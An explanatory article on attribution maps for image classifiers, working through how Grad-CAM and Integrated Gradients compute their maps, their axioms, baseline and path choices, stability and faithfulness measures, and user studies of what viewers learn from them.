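# Attribution methods such as Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients: what they show about one prediction and how far it can be trusted

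## What it means to attribute a prediction to its inputs

An attribution method takes a single prediction of a neural network and gives each input feature a number for its part in that prediction. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, where the features are pixels. Researchers usually show each pixel's number as a colour at that pixel's position in the image. The resulting picture is called an attribution map, a saliency map or a heatmap. Grad-CAM (2016) and Integrated Gradients (2017) are two of the best-known methods.

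If software classifies a pathology image as malignant, a doctor may need to know which features of the image led to that result, as Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) write in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on attribution methods, lists attribution, relevance, importance, contribution, sensitivity and saliency as words that authors use for the same thing. But these words do not always mean the same thing, which causes some of the disagreement about heatmaps.

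### Scores and gradients

An image classifier is a function from pixels to class scores. A 224 × 224 colour image enters the network as 150,528 numbers, three per pixel, and the network returns one score per class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

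Attribution methods usually work on the score for a class rather than its probability. The probability of "dog" can rise merely because the score for "cat" has fallen, which is why Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the score when generating images that a network would rate highly for a given class.

The gradient measures how fast the score changes when each input number changes by a very small amount. If the gradient for one input number is 2, raising that number by 0.001 raises the score by about 0.002. One backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all 150,528 numbers at once, which is why so many methods start from them. Together they give a linear approximation of the network, score ≈ w·x + b, where w is the list of gradients. This approximation is good very close to the image but can be badly wrong farther away, because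 the network is not linear.

### One prediction, not the network in general

Attribution means identifying which parts of a particular input produced its score. This is different from finding what the network responds to in general, and Simonyan and colleagues did both in the same paper. To picture a class in general, they started from a blank image and let an optimiser adjust the pixels until the class score was high, with a penalty on large pixel values. The resulting image does not correspond to any one photograph. To explain one photograph, they computed the gradient of its class score with respect to each pixel and coloured the pixel by the size of that gradient.

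Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that features that matter to a model overall may not matter near one particular input, and vice versa. For example, a network might rely on snow in most of its wolf photographs, but the attribution map for a wolf standing on bare rock would not show this.

There is no unique way to attribute even a single prediction to its input features. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that there are as many unknowns as features but only one prediction to constrain them, so infinitely many assignments fit. Researchers narrow the choice by requiring attributions to have certain properties. The best known is completeness, which requires the attributions to add up to the score of the input minus the score of a baseline, a reference input such as a black image. Infinitely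 many assignments still satisfy completeness, so every method adds its own definition of importance.

### Two meanings of "important"

Suppose a model computes the score 3a + 0.1b from the inputs a = 0.1 and b = 10. Which input matters more?

The gradient is 3 for a and 0.1 for b, so a ranks first by a factor of thirty. But a contributes only 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 to the score, while b contributes 0.1 × 10 = 1, so b ranks first by contribution. Both rankings are correct because the gradient measures how a small change in each input would affect the score, while the contribution measures how much of the present score of 1.3 came from each input.

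Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, make the same point with an investment example. Capital in ten years is 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second. Someone who puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second will have $115,000, of which $105,000 comes from the first. An extra dollar would still be better spent on the second, where it returns $10 rather than $1.05. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution and the contribution a global one. This can be confusing because most authors use "global" for explanations of a whole model. Yeh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, use the same terms as Ancona and colleagues and advise against comparing local attributions with global ones.

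A contribution also depends on the baseline, which is the value that counts as "absent" for an input. The figures above use a baseline of zero. If b's normal value were 10 and we used that as the baseline, b would have contributed nothing.

In a network, the two meanings can give completely different results. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced Integrated Gradients, describes a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its only input grows and then stays flat. On the flat part, the gradient is zero, although the input is responsible for the entire score.

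### The main families of methods

Plain gradient methods, following Simonyan and colleagues, use the gradient itself or a close variant, such as the gradient multiplied by the input. Path methods, typically Integrated Gradients, average the gradient over a series of inputs between the baseline and the actual image, which avoids the problem of flat spots, where the gradient is close to zero. Class activation maps, including Grad-CAM, use the last convolutional layer, which holds a coarse grid of detected patterns. In ResNet-50, a common network, this grid is 7 × 7 (Fel, 2025, *Sparks of Explainability*). Enlarged to the size of the photograph, it becomes a smooth blob rather than the speckle that a gradient produces.

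The remaining family of methods hides or varies parts of the input and records how the output changes. Occlusion is the oldest of these methods. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus covered portions of an image and watched the classifier's output. The resulting map depends a good deal on the size of the patch. In the examples of Ancona and colleagues, only the larger grey squares produced maps that centred on the main subject.

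LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, first divides the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. It makes many copies of the image with random sets of patches greyed out, runs the network on each copy, and gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. Then it fits a linear model that predicts the network's output from whether each of a small number of patches is visible. The weights of that model are the attributions. LIME works with any classifier because it needs only the outputs, but it is slow, and in 2016 it took about ten minutes per image for the Inception network. It also can't explain some behaviour, such as a model labelling sepia photographs "retro", because no individual patch is responsible for the label.

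SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory. It treats the features as players and the model's score as their joint winnings. A feature's value is a weighted average of how much the score rises when that feature joins, taken over every combination of the other features. The number of combinations doubles with each extra feature, so SHAP has to sample them for all but very small problems.

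On a linear model with a zero baseline, occlusion, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients all give the same attributions. They differ when features interact. Suppose a network gives "cat" a score of 1 if it detects an ear or a tail, and the photograph has both. Covering either one alone leaves the score unchanged, so occlusion with one patch at a time credits both with zero. The Shapley values are one half each. Now suppose the network gives that score only if it detects both the ear and the tail. Occlusion credits each with the full score, for a total of 2, but the Shapley values are still one half each, so the two networks get the same Shapley map even though they work differently.

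No attribution method that assigns one number to each feature can fully describe how features interact. Ancona and colleagues proved that Integrated Gradients, occlusion and three related methods account correctly for every subset of features only when the network behaves linearly. Abhishek and Kamath (2022), in *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision*, caution that results from methods that hide parts of the input hold for the exact parts and alteration tested, and may not carry over to others.

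### Stability, faithfulness and plausibility

With so many methods and no agreed definition of importance, people need some way to judge a map. Three properties come up constantly.

A map is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the network used, and plausible to the extent that it convinces a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complain that authors often conflate the two, which they consider dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that sounds right but has little to do with how the model reached its output.

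A map is stable to the extent that it changes little when the input changes slightly and the network still predicts the same class. Fel gives the usual formula, from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola in 2018, which measures the worst case as the largest ratio of change in the map to change in the input, among all inputs within a fixed distance of the original. Other authors average over the neighbourhood, but a method can do well on average and still fail badly at one point.

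An example that extends one of Fel's shows how independent the three properties are. The network sees a photograph of a cat on a lawn and bases its "cat" score entirely on the grass.

If a network predicts "cat" from the grass in a photograph, a map that highlights the cat's face is plausible but not faithful. It is also unstable if the highlighted region moves to the tail when someone saves the photograph at slightly lower quality. A method that always highlights the top edge of the picture is perfectly stable, but here that edge is sky, which did not affect the score, and nobody would find the map convincing. A map that highlights the grass is faithful, but most viewers will take it for an error. If a little noise makes the network rely on a fence behind the cat instead, while still predicting "cat", an accurate map has to move from the grass to the fence, so it is faithful without being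 stable.

Many researchers treat instability as proof that a method is unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg trace that inference to the assumption that, on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. If this holds, a method that produces different maps for two nearly identical images with the same prediction is unfaithful. In the fence example the assumption is false, and the difference between the maps reflects a real change in the network. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal et al., 2022) addresses this problem by comparing the change in the explanation with the change in the model's behaviour, including its internal representations, instead of with the change in the input alone.

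You can't tell which of two attribution maps is more faithful by looking at them. Ancona and colleagues compared maps from Integrated Gradients and occlusion for a handwritten zero. The Integrated Gradients map was less scattered and highlighted the empty middle of the digit, which seems a sensible clue for a zero. The researchers then deleted pixels in the order each map ranked them. For roughly the first 20 pixels, those chosen by the occlusion map had more effect on the score, but after that Integrated Gradients did better. Which map seemed more faithful therefore depended on how many pixels were removed. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that a strictly faithful explanation will ever be found, and call for measuring how faithful an explanation is.

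"Stability" has other meanings in the literature, and results under one do not transfer to another. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) runs the same method 50 times on the same input, because LIME and SHAP sample at random and can rank features differently each time. On the paper's four datasets, SHAP's rankings generally varied less between runs than LIME's. Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients have no random step in their standard forms, so they do not have this problem. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) uses the word to mean that the prediction stays the same when more features are added to those the explanation selected.

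### Measuring how far two maps agree

Measuring stability means comparing the map before a perturbation with the map after it. Ghorbani and colleagues used two measures that later work widely adopted. Spearman's rank correlation, here simply rank correlation, compares how the two maps rank all features. It runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for the same order. Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scored features that the maps have in common.

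Here is an invented input with five features, and its attributions before and after two different perturbations:

| Feature | Original | After noise | After compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| E | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The original order is A, B, C, D, E. After noise it is B, D, A, C, E, so features A to E have moved by 2, 1, 1, 2 and 0 places. Without ties, rank correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared moves) / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of features. The squared moves add up to 10, so the rank correlation is 1 − 60/120 = 0.5. After compression the order is B, A, E, D, C. The moves are 1, 1, 2, 0 and 2, and their squares also add up to 10, so the rank correlation is again 0.5.

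Top-2 overlap separates the two cases. The original top pair is A and B. Noise changes it to B and D, an overlap of 0.5, while compression leaves the pair unchanged, an overlap of 1. Someone who looks only at the hottest parts of a map would notice the noise but miss the compression.

Both measures need some care. Rank correlation gives changes in the order of thousands of irrelevant background pixels the same weight as changes in the order of the pixels that matter. It can also overstate how similar two maps are, because pixels that are zero in both count as agreement. *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018) shows that two random maps of 784 pixels reach a correlation above 0.8 once half of the pixels are zero in both.

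The top-k overlap expected by chance depends on k. Two unrelated maps of a 224 × 224 image would share about 2% of their top 1,000 pixels, so an overlap of 30% is well above chance. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021) compares the top half of the words in a sentence, where unrelated rankings would share about 50%. Neither measure accounts for distance, so if a speckled map shifts by a single pixel, its top-k overlap with the original can drop sharply even though a person sees the same picture.

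## How Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients produce a map

Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients both start from gradients of a class score. Grad-CAM computes the gradient once, for the actual image, with respect to a layer deep inside the network. Integrated Gradients computes it with respect to the pixels, for each of a series of images between the baseline and the actual image.

### Grad-CAM step by step

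A convolutional layer outputs a set of feature maps, each a small grid of numbers for how strongly some pattern, such as an ear or striped fur, appears at each place in the image. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the last convolutional layer because deeper layers detect more meaningful patterns, while the fully connected layers that often follow lose spatial information.

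To make a map for one class:

1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps A₁, A₂ and so on, along with the class score y.
2. Run a backward pass from y to the last convolutional layer. This gives a gradient for every cell of every feature map.
3. Average the gradients over each feature map to get its weight.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the results cell by cell.
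5. Set negative cells to zero.
6. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image, blending neighbouring cells so that the result is smooth.

With Z for the number of cells in the grid, steps 3 to 5 are:

wₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

map(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ wₖ × Aₖ(i, j))

Suppose the class is "cat" and the layer has only two feature maps. One detects pointed ears and is [[4, 0], [0, 0]], meaning a pointed ear at the top left. The other detects floppy ears and is [[0, 0], [0, 2]], meaning a floppy ear at the bottom right. Their weights are 0.5 and −1, because pointed ears raise the "cat" score and floppy ears lower it. The weighted sum is [[2, 0], [0, −2]]. Setting the negative cell to zero leaves [[2, 0], [0, 0]], which becomes a warm patch over the top left corner of the photograph.

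Grad-CAM can produce a map for any class, not only the one the network predicted. Selvaraju and colleagues gave a question-answering network a photograph of a fire hydrant and asked what colour it was. The Grad-CAM map for the answer "red" highlighted the red lower part, and the map for "yellow" highlighted the yellow cap. Some other methods don't separate classes this way. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, gave nearly identical maps for a cat and a dog in the same photograph.

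Grad-CAM generalises an older method, class activation mapping (CAM), which works only if the network averages each feature map to a single number and feeds these averages straight into a linear classifier. Other networks must be rebuilt and retrained before CAM can be used, whereas Grad-CAM leaves the network as it is. Selvaraju and colleagues reported that rebuilding and retraining VGG-16, a common network with fully connected layers, raised its classification error from 30.4% to 33.4%.

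In networks that have the form CAM requires, such as ResNet-50, Grad-CAM and CAM give the same map up to a constant factor. The gradient for every cell of a feature map is the classifier's weight for that feature map divided by Z. This gradient doesn't depend on the image, so two Grad-CAM maps for the same class differ only because the feature maps differ. In VGG-16, the fully connected layers make the gradients depend on the image, and Grad-CAM's weights are only a linear approximation of what happens after the last convolutional layer.

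### What Grad-CAM leaves out

The most visible loss is fine detail. On a 224 × 224 image, each cell of a 7 × 7 grid stands for a square of 32 × 32 pixels. VGG-16's last convolutional layer has a 14 × 14 grid, which is still coarse. When Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps as a starting point for outlining objects, the result missed some bicycles, perhaps because their frames were too thin for the grid. Enlarging the grid also colours pixels that lie under a high-value cell, even though the network may have ignored them.

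Earlier layers have finer grids, but their maps are worse at locating the object. Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps got steadily worse towards the shallower layers of VGG-16, and that in ResNets the maps changed most at the layers that shrink the grid. To get a sharper picture, they multiplied the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map pixel by pixel and called the result Guided Grad-CAM. For "tiger cat" it shows the stripes as well as the cat's location. They used this version in their main user studies. But Abhishek and Kamath point out that it has the same limitation as guided backpropagation, which removes negative gradients.

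Step 5 of Grad-CAM discards evidence against the class. In the example with the ears, the floppy ear lowered the "cat" score by as much as the pointed ear raised it. If the network has the form CAM requires, the cells of the weighted sum add up to the class score, apart from any constant term, so the score here is 2 − 2 = 0. But the map shows only a bright patch on the pointed ear, so a reader can't tell from it that there was no net evidence for a cat.

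Selvaraju and colleagues also propose reversing the sign of the gradients, which recovers the missing half. In the example, the weights become −0.5 and 1, and the map becomes [[0, 0], [0, 2]], which highlights the floppy ear. Most Grad-CAM users, though, look only at the positive map.

Selvaraju and colleagues justify setting negative cells to zero partly by how well the maps locate objects. They drew a box around the largest bright region and compared it with a box a person had drawn around the object. The error rate was about 60% with this step and 75% without it. This is good evidence that the step helps locate objects, but it doesn't show that the map is more faithful to the network, which may rely on something outside the box. In the same test, using the absolute values of the gradients gave a slightly lower error than standard Grad-CAM (58.2% against 59.7%). They noted that these maps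 looked a bit worse and that the test is a weak measure of how well a map separates classes, since most of its images contain only one class.

Averaging the gradients can also hide something the network uses. Suppose a feature map detects wheels, and the score rises if a wheel is on the left but falls by the same amount if it is on the right. The gradients are positive in the left half and negative in the right half, so they average to zero. The feature map gets no weight, and wheels disappear from the Grad-CAM map even though their position affects the score. This cannot happen in ResNet-50, where every cell of a feature map has the same gradient, but it can in a network with fully connected layers.

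### Saturation

Integrated Gradients addresses saturation, where a feature has already had its full effect on the score and its gradient is close to zero.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows how the output of Inception V4, an image classifier, changes as a black image is gradually brightened into a photograph. The score for the correct class climbs quickly while the image is still dark, then levels off. The large gradients therefore all occur early, and the gradient at the finished photograph reveals little about how the network reached its score.

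The function from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that rises and then stays flat is:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The function f(x) equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2, the gradient and the gradient multiplied by the input are both 0, but f(2) − f(0) = 1.

### The Integrated Gradients formula

Integrated Gradients draws a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and averages the gradient along it. For each feature i, it multiplies that average by how far the feature has moved from its baseline value:

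IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. With a black baseline, α = 0.3 gives the photograph at 30% of its brightness. The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) converts a rate of change into an amount of change. If a pixel rises from 0 to 0.8 and the average gradient along the way is 2, its attribution is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6.

For the function above, with input 2 and baseline 0, the points on the line are 2α. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the line, where 2α is below 1, and 0 on the second half, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals f(2) − f(0).

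Nobody can calculate this integral exactly for a large network, so software replaces it with a sum over m equally spaced points:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂f(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

With five steps, the points in the example are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.4, so the attribution is 0.8 instead of 1. With 51 steps, it is about 0.98. With a single step, the only point is the input, and the formula reduces to the gradient there multiplied by the difference from the baseline, which gives an attribution of 0.

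Each pixel of a colour image has three colour values and therefore three attributions, which researchers add together for display. The sum can be negative. In a network that grades diabetic eye disease, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan found positive attributions around the edges of lesions and negative ones inside them, and concluded that the network focuses on the boundary. A map that set negative values to zero would have left out the negative attributions inside the lesions.

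### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues wrote down axioms, properties that any reasonable attribution method should have, and looked for a method that satisfied all of them. They took this approach because they couldn't think of an experiment that would separate a bad attribution method from a badly behaved network or from the effects of altering the image. For example, if altering the highest-ranked pixels lowers the score, those pixels may have mattered to the prediction, or the altered image may be so unnatural that the network fails on it for unrelated reasons.

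Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, which means that its attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the model's output for the input x and for the baseline x′. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because the method adds up the small changes in output along a path from x′ to x. Researchers can therefore add up attributions over groups of features. For one molecule that a network classified as active against a biological target, Sundararajan and colleagues calculated that pairs of atoms joined by a bond contributed 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs −3%. Completeness matters most when people use the output as a number, such as an insurance premium, rather than just to pick the top class.

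Sensitivity has two parts. The first is that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and the network gives them different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. The plain gradient fails this requirement in the saturation example. Completeness guarantees it, because the one feature that differs has to account for the whole change in output. The second part, sometimes called the dummy axiom, requires an attribution of zero for any feature that never affects the output.

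Implementation invariance requires two networks that give the same output for every possible input to get the same attributions, however differently they compute it. Here are two small networks of this kind:

max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))

max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

The two networks subtract the 1 at different stages but always give the same output. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both return 1, and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero attributes 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ in each. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass contributions back from layer to layer, give different attributions for the two networks. They replace the gradient at each layer with a ratio of finite differences. The chain rule makes gradients independent of the intermediate steps, but it doesn't hold for these ratios. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients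 Attribution Method* (2023), many other methods satisfy the axiom, including SHAP and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the image.

Grad-CAM does not satisfy it, because its map depends on an internal layer. Suppose the last convolutional layer of a network flipped every feature map left to right, and the network then averaged each one as before. The averages and scores would stay the same, but the warm patch would move to the opposite side of the photograph. This dependence should concern anyone who only cares how the output depends on the pixels, though it may not matter to someone who wants to know how a particular network works inside.

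Linearity requires that if a network's output is a weighted sum of two other networks' outputs, its attributions are the same weighted sum of those networks' attributions. For instance, if a hospital averages the scores of two classifiers, the attributions for the average score are the average of the two classifiers' attributions.

Integrated Gradients shares these properties with other path methods, since each path from the baseline to the input gives a different method. Citing a result that the economist Eric Friedman proved for dividing a project's cost among its participants, Sundararajan and colleagues state that path methods are the only ones that always satisfy completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and the dummy axiom. They also require symmetry, which means that two features must get equal attributions if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values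 in the input and in the baseline. Among methods that use a single path, only Integrated Gradients, which follows the straight line, guarantees this.

Wang and colleagues warn that a method can satisfy axioms like these without producing a meaningful or useful explanation. The axioms also do not specify which baseline to use, and changing the baseline can change the entire map.

### Choosing a baseline

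For image classifiers, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the baseline. They advise checking that its score is close to zero, so that the attributions can be read as parts of the input's score. A good baseline should also contain no signal, which a low score doesn't guarantee. For example, someone could make tiny, carefully chosen changes to a photograph of a microscope so that its "elephant" score is zero, but attributions measured from that photograph would partly reflect the microscope.

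A drawback of using a black image as the baseline is that black pixels in the photograph get no attribution. Their value is 0 in both the input and the baseline, so (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is 0 and the attribution is 0 whatever the gradient. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, for example, the map for a correctly classified killer whale leaves out the black parts of the whale.

A classifier might treat the darkness of a single pixel as its only evidence for a killer whale, with a score of 1 − p, where p is the pixel's brightness from 0 to 1. If the pixel is black, the score is 1. The gradient is −1 everywhere, so a black baseline gives the pixel an attribution of (0 − 0) × (−1) = 0, even though the score depends on it entirely. A white baseline gives it (0 − 1) × (−1) = 1. Completeness holds in both cases, because the attribution equals the pixel's score minus the baseline's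 score: 1 − 1 = 0 for black and 1 − 0 = 1 for white. The white baseline has the same problem with white pixels, which would get an attribution of 0.

The same difficulty arises outside images. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. An all-zero baseline would represent a deadly condition rather than missing information. If a patient's blood sugar were zero, it would get no attribution for the patient's high risk.

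The same article compares several alternatives for images:

- The maximum distance baseline sets each pixel to the valid value furthest from its actual one. No pixel can match its baseline, but the baseline now contains a lot of information about the photograph.
- A blurred copy of the photograph looks like a natural way to remove information. It tends to give less attribution to pixels that resemble their neighbours, because blurring hardly changes them.
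- An image of random noise has no preferred colour, but some of its pixels will match the photograph by chance and lose their attribution.

For text, the usual baseline replaces each word's vector with zeros. No real word has that vector, but Sundararajan and colleagues argue that the baseline works because training tends to give unimportant words small vectors.

### Choosing a path and the number of steps

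Even with a fixed baseline, the path affects how credit is divided among features. For the function x₁ × x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), raising both inputs together gives each an attribution of 0.5. If x₁ rises first, the output stays at 0 because x₂ is still 0, so x₁ gets 0. Raising x₂ afterwards takes the output from 0 to 1, so x₂ gets 1. Reversing the order gives x₁ all the credit instead. The attributions add up to 1 on every path, so completeness is not a basis for choosing between them.

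Shapley values deal with this by averaging over all orders, which also gives 0.5 each here. But the two methods can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the smaller of two inputs, min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). On the straight line x₁ is always smaller, so Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to x₁. Shapley values still give 0.5 each, since the output stays at 0 until both inputs have risen. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer over the other seems somewhat subjective. Their practical argument for the straight line is that it takes less computation. For a 100 × 100 image with one feature per pixel, following a single order means running the network 10,000 times.

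Integrated Gradients usually needs far fewer runs. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to come within 5% of the integral, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* used 50 steps, and the demonstration with Inception V4 used 500.

Completeness provides a check on the number of steps, which is too low if the attributions don't add up to approximately f(x) − f(x′). In the saturation example, five steps gave a total of 0.8 instead of 1. A total close to f(x) − f(x′) doesn't prove that there were enough steps, because errors in individual pixels can cancel.

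### Guided, Blur and expected gradients

Integrated Gradients maps of photographs often have bright specks in places that seem unrelated to the object. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) trace some of this noise to the straight path. They found parts of the path where the score hardly changed but the gradients of individual pixels were large. The contributions of these pixels cancel in the total but still appear in the map. For example, one background pixel might have an attribution of 5 and another −5, which satisfies completeness but leaves two bright specks. The gradients of a single pixel don't reliably cancel from one step to the next either, because they tend to point in similar directions along the path.

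Guided Integrated Gradients determines its path one step at a time. At each step, it computes the gradients of all the pixels that haven't yet reached their final values and moves only those with the smallest gradients, for example the lowest 10%, towards the photograph. Pixels with large gradients are moved later, when their gradients may have fallen. The method keeps completeness because it still follows a path from the baseline to the input. It loses linearity in general, because the path for a combination of two networks can differ from the path for either one. It is also slower in practice, because each step depends on the previous one, so the steps for one image can't be processed in parallel.

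Blur Integrated Gradients, from *Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020), is designed to avoid artefacts (information that was not in the original photograph) in the intermediate images. It accumulates gradients along a path of increasingly blurred copies of the photograph. The user chooses a maximum blur instead of a baseline colour, and this blur should be strong enough to remove all information.

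Expected gradients, from *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), avoids depending on a single baseline by averaging Integrated Gradients over many, typically images from the training data. In the killer whale example, if the pixel has an average brightness of 0.4 in those images, its attribution is (0 − 0.4) × (−1) = 0.4, so a black pixel can now receive attribution. Completeness now means that the attributions add up to the input's score minus the average score of the baselines.

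When averaging over many baselines, each sample needs only one randomly drawn baseline and one random point on the line between it and the input. Two hundred samples require 200 gradient computations in total, rather than 200 for each baseline. The user still has to decide which images to draw baselines from. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) criticises the method for weighting all baselines equally, regardless of their relevance to the input, and proposes giving them different weights.

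It isn't clear that these changes make the maps more faithful. Kapishnikov and colleagues report that their method beat related ones in nearly every experiment. In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, however, the best method for ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs depended on whether the test deleted or inserted pixels. The deletion test removes pixels in the order of their attributions, and a lower result is better because the score should fall quickly. Guided Integrated Gradients got 0.038, Blur 0.049 and the original method 0.055. In the insertion test, where a higher result is better, the original method got 0.320, Guided 0.279 and Blur 0.259. The ranking was the same in both tests for a vision transformer, a network without the usual convolutional layers.

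### The two methods compared

| | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Coarse grid, such as 7 × 7 or 14 × 14, enlarged to the image | Individual pixels |
| Access needed | Feature maps of an internal layer and their gradients | Gradients of the output with respect to the input |
| Cost per image | One forward pass and part of a backward pass | Usually 20 to 300 forward and backward passes |
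| Guarantees | No completeness or implementation invariance in general | Completeness, sensitivity, implementation invariance, linearity, symmetry |
| Arbitrary choices | Layer, averaging of gradients, removal of negative values | Baseline, path, number of steps |
| Evidence against the class | Removed, unless the user makes a second map | Kept as negative attributions |

Both methods need gradients, so neither works for someone who can only send images to a network and read the scores. Occlusion and LIME are the usual options in that case. Grad-CAM also needs a layer whose values still correspond to places in the image. A vision transformer has no final convolutional layer of the usual kind, so the benchmark study used the transformer's final features instead.

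The computation that Integrated Gradients needs is less of a problem than it looks in the table, because a computer can process many steps at once. But it still matters to anyone who wants maps for a million images, and Grad-CAM needs much less.

The last arbitrary choice is how to turn the numbers into colours. The maps in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* show absolute values, so evidence for and against the class looks the same, and they cap the top 1% of attributions so that a few extreme pixels don't make the rest invisible. The benchmark study rescales every map to run from 0 to 1. After such rescaling, a map's brightest point is equally bright whether the class has a very low score or a very high one, so a reader can't tell from the colours alone how much of the score they represent.

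## The case for explaining one prediction at a time

Defenders of attribution maps point out that people act on single predictions. A dermatologist has to decide whether a particular patient needs a biopsy, and a network's accuracy on 10,000 earlier photographs doesn't show whether its prediction for that patient is right.

Suppose a network gives two moles the same high score for "malignant". In one photograph the score comes from the mole's ragged border, and in the other it comes from ink that someone drew on the skin before surgery. A ranking of features averaged over the whole dataset would put borders near the top. That ranking would be correct, but it wouldn't show that the second patient's score came from ink. Positive and negative contributions can also cancel in an average. If a feature adds 1 to the score for half the patients and subtracts 1 for the other half, its average contribution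 is 0, even though it changed every patient's score.

Alam, Bagheri Zadeh and Sheikh-Akbari (2025) argue in *Attribution-Based Explainability in Medical Imaging* that a heatmap lets a clinician check whether the highlighted area is a lesion or an irrelevant artefact. Rules and dataset-wide importance scores don't allow this check because they don't link a prediction to a place in the image. The paper adds that doctors are less likely to adopt a tool if they can't examine the reasons for its recommendations. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* suggests that retina specialists could use Integrated Gradients to settle borderline grades of diabetic eye disease, and that a doctor who understands a network's weaknesses can compensate for them.

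Correct predictions can need explaining too. Selvaraju and colleagues asked a question-answering network what the person in a photograph was hitting. It answered "tennis ball", but they concluded from the maps that the answer came from the context rather than the ball. The answer would still count as correct in a measure of accuracy. They warn that such a network could be risky in real use, and that its answers alone don't reveal the problem.

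Maps are also quick to compute. According to Selvaraju and colleagues, Grad-CAM is typically about ten times more efficient than methods that alter the image and run the network again. Abhishek and Kamath mention a more rigorous method related to occlusion that took 70 minutes per image for VGG-16, even on a graphics processor. Neither Grad-CAM nor Integrated Gradients requires retraining, so a hospital with access to a network's internals can apply them to the network it already uses. The alternative is a simpler model that people can read directly, but Selvaraju and colleagues argue that this usually means giving up some accuracy.

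### What viewers could tell from the maps

Selvaraju and colleagues ran two studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They tested Guided Grad-CAM, a sharper version of Grad-CAM. Both studies used maps from VGG-16 and from AlexNet, an older and less accurate network.

One study tested whether viewers could tell which class a map was for. The researchers chose photographs with exactly two kinds of labelled object and used four methods to map each kind separately, producing 360 maps for 90 pairs of image and category. They asked 43 workers which of the two categories each map depicted, and collected nine ratings per map. Workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation alone. Adding Grad-CAM to deconvolution, a gradient method similar to guided backpropagation, also raised accuracy, from 53.33% to about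 61%.

Grad-CAM therefore added information about the class. But even with the best maps, the workers were wrong nearly 40% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing between the two categories.

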